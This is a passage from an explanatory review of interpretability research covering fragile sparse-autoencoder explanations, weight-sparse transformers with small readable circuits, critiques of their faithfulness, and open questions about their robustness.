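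Part of this instability comes from the language model. Its predicted next token changed after 21 percent of single-word replacements, and Ladner and Althoff attribute the low number of guaranteed features to this. A different next token is not always a mistake, since a different continuation may be appropriate after a synonym, but it shows that the computation changed. Their results therefore combine fragility in the language model with fragility in the explanation, whereas Li, Srinivas and colleagues found attacks that mainly affected the explanation. Making the language model more robust could reduce the first kind of fragility, but reducing the second requires better SAEs.

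### Weight-sparse transformers

Researchers could avoid unreliable replacements if the network itself were readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI attempted this by training small language models on Python code with most of the weights set to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, and gradually reduced how many they kept. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

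Gao and colleagues made up 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string of text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that performed well when every other part of the model stayed at its average activation. The circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, or dense, model that predicted text equally well overall. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects the opening mark, another records which type it is, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

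Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar capability, partly because current chips are designed to multiply dense blocks of numbers. At a fixed model size, making the weights sparser improved interpretability but reduced capability. Increasing the model size while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both. The tradeoff therefore depends on model size, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in November 2026. Gao and colleagues do not expect the method to produce models as capable as the best dense ones.

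The small circuits may also be unfaithful to the model. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) mostly confirmed on three tasks in ordinary English that sparse models have smaller circuits. But the search could also find circuits for tasks the model does not do. Drori changed a pronoun task so that the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 components (neurons or similarly small units) still achieved over 95 percent accuracy on this nonsense task, compared with about 10 components for the real one.

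In another test, the model had to choose the pronoun that matched the first of two names. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Many of the circuits did this and failed when both people had the same gender. The full model was right 81 percent of the time on those sentences, so it must have been doing something else. Drori replaced the removed components with zeros instead of the averages Gao and colleagues used, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Drori attributes the circuits' failures to the search method, not to sparse training.

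Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single weights instead of searching for circuits. They set one weight to zero, found where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model describe what those places had in common. They then restored the weight only where the description applied. A description passed if restoring the weight there recovered at least 75 percent of the lost performance and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25 percent. Descriptions passed on new text for 15 percent of the nonzero weights in the model of Gao and colleagues and 10 percent in another sparse model, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two dense models. Most weights remain unexplained even in the sparse models, and a description of when a weight matters doesn't explain what it does.

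### What nobody has measured in sparse models

Gao and colleagues did not test their models against a general adversarial attack, or measure how well the models work after losing random components. Studies from 2026 do not seem to have done so either. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), for example, trains models at several levels of sparsity, but it examines the effect on claims about circuits, not on robustness.

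Gao and colleagues used a circuit in a sparse model to find two of the model's weaknesses. The model's task is to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages this signal over the whole text and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Suppose a nested list has two opening brackets among ten tokens, giving an average of 0.2, a simple list has one, giving 0.1, and the threshold is 0.15. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment can raise the simple list's average to nearly 0.2, and doubling the length of the nested list lowers its average to 0.1. Both changes caused errors in the sparse model. The second also caused errors in dense models of similar capability, so it is not evidence that sparsity makes models fragile. The work does show that a readable circuit can help people find weaknesses,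 including ones that less readable models share.

The evidence on how well these models tolerate losing components is indirect. Removing the whole circuit for a task severely damaged performance, so the rest of the model did not contain a good backup. Gao and colleagues did find some redundancy in the bracket circuit, where an attention layer largely repeated the work of the one before it. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that removing a single weight had a sizable effect much more often in sparse models than in dense ones. This does not by itself show that sparse models tolerate damage less well, because each weight is a larger share of a sparse model. If a sparse model has a hundredth as many nonzero weights, removing one of them is like removing a hundred from the dense model.

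A fairer test would remove the same percentage of nonzero weights from a sparse and a dense model that predict text equally well. In theory, the sparse model's predictions would probably worsen more, because it has less room for redundancy. But it might resist adversarial inputs better if its features overlap less. Researchers could test both predictions on the models Gao and colleagues released.
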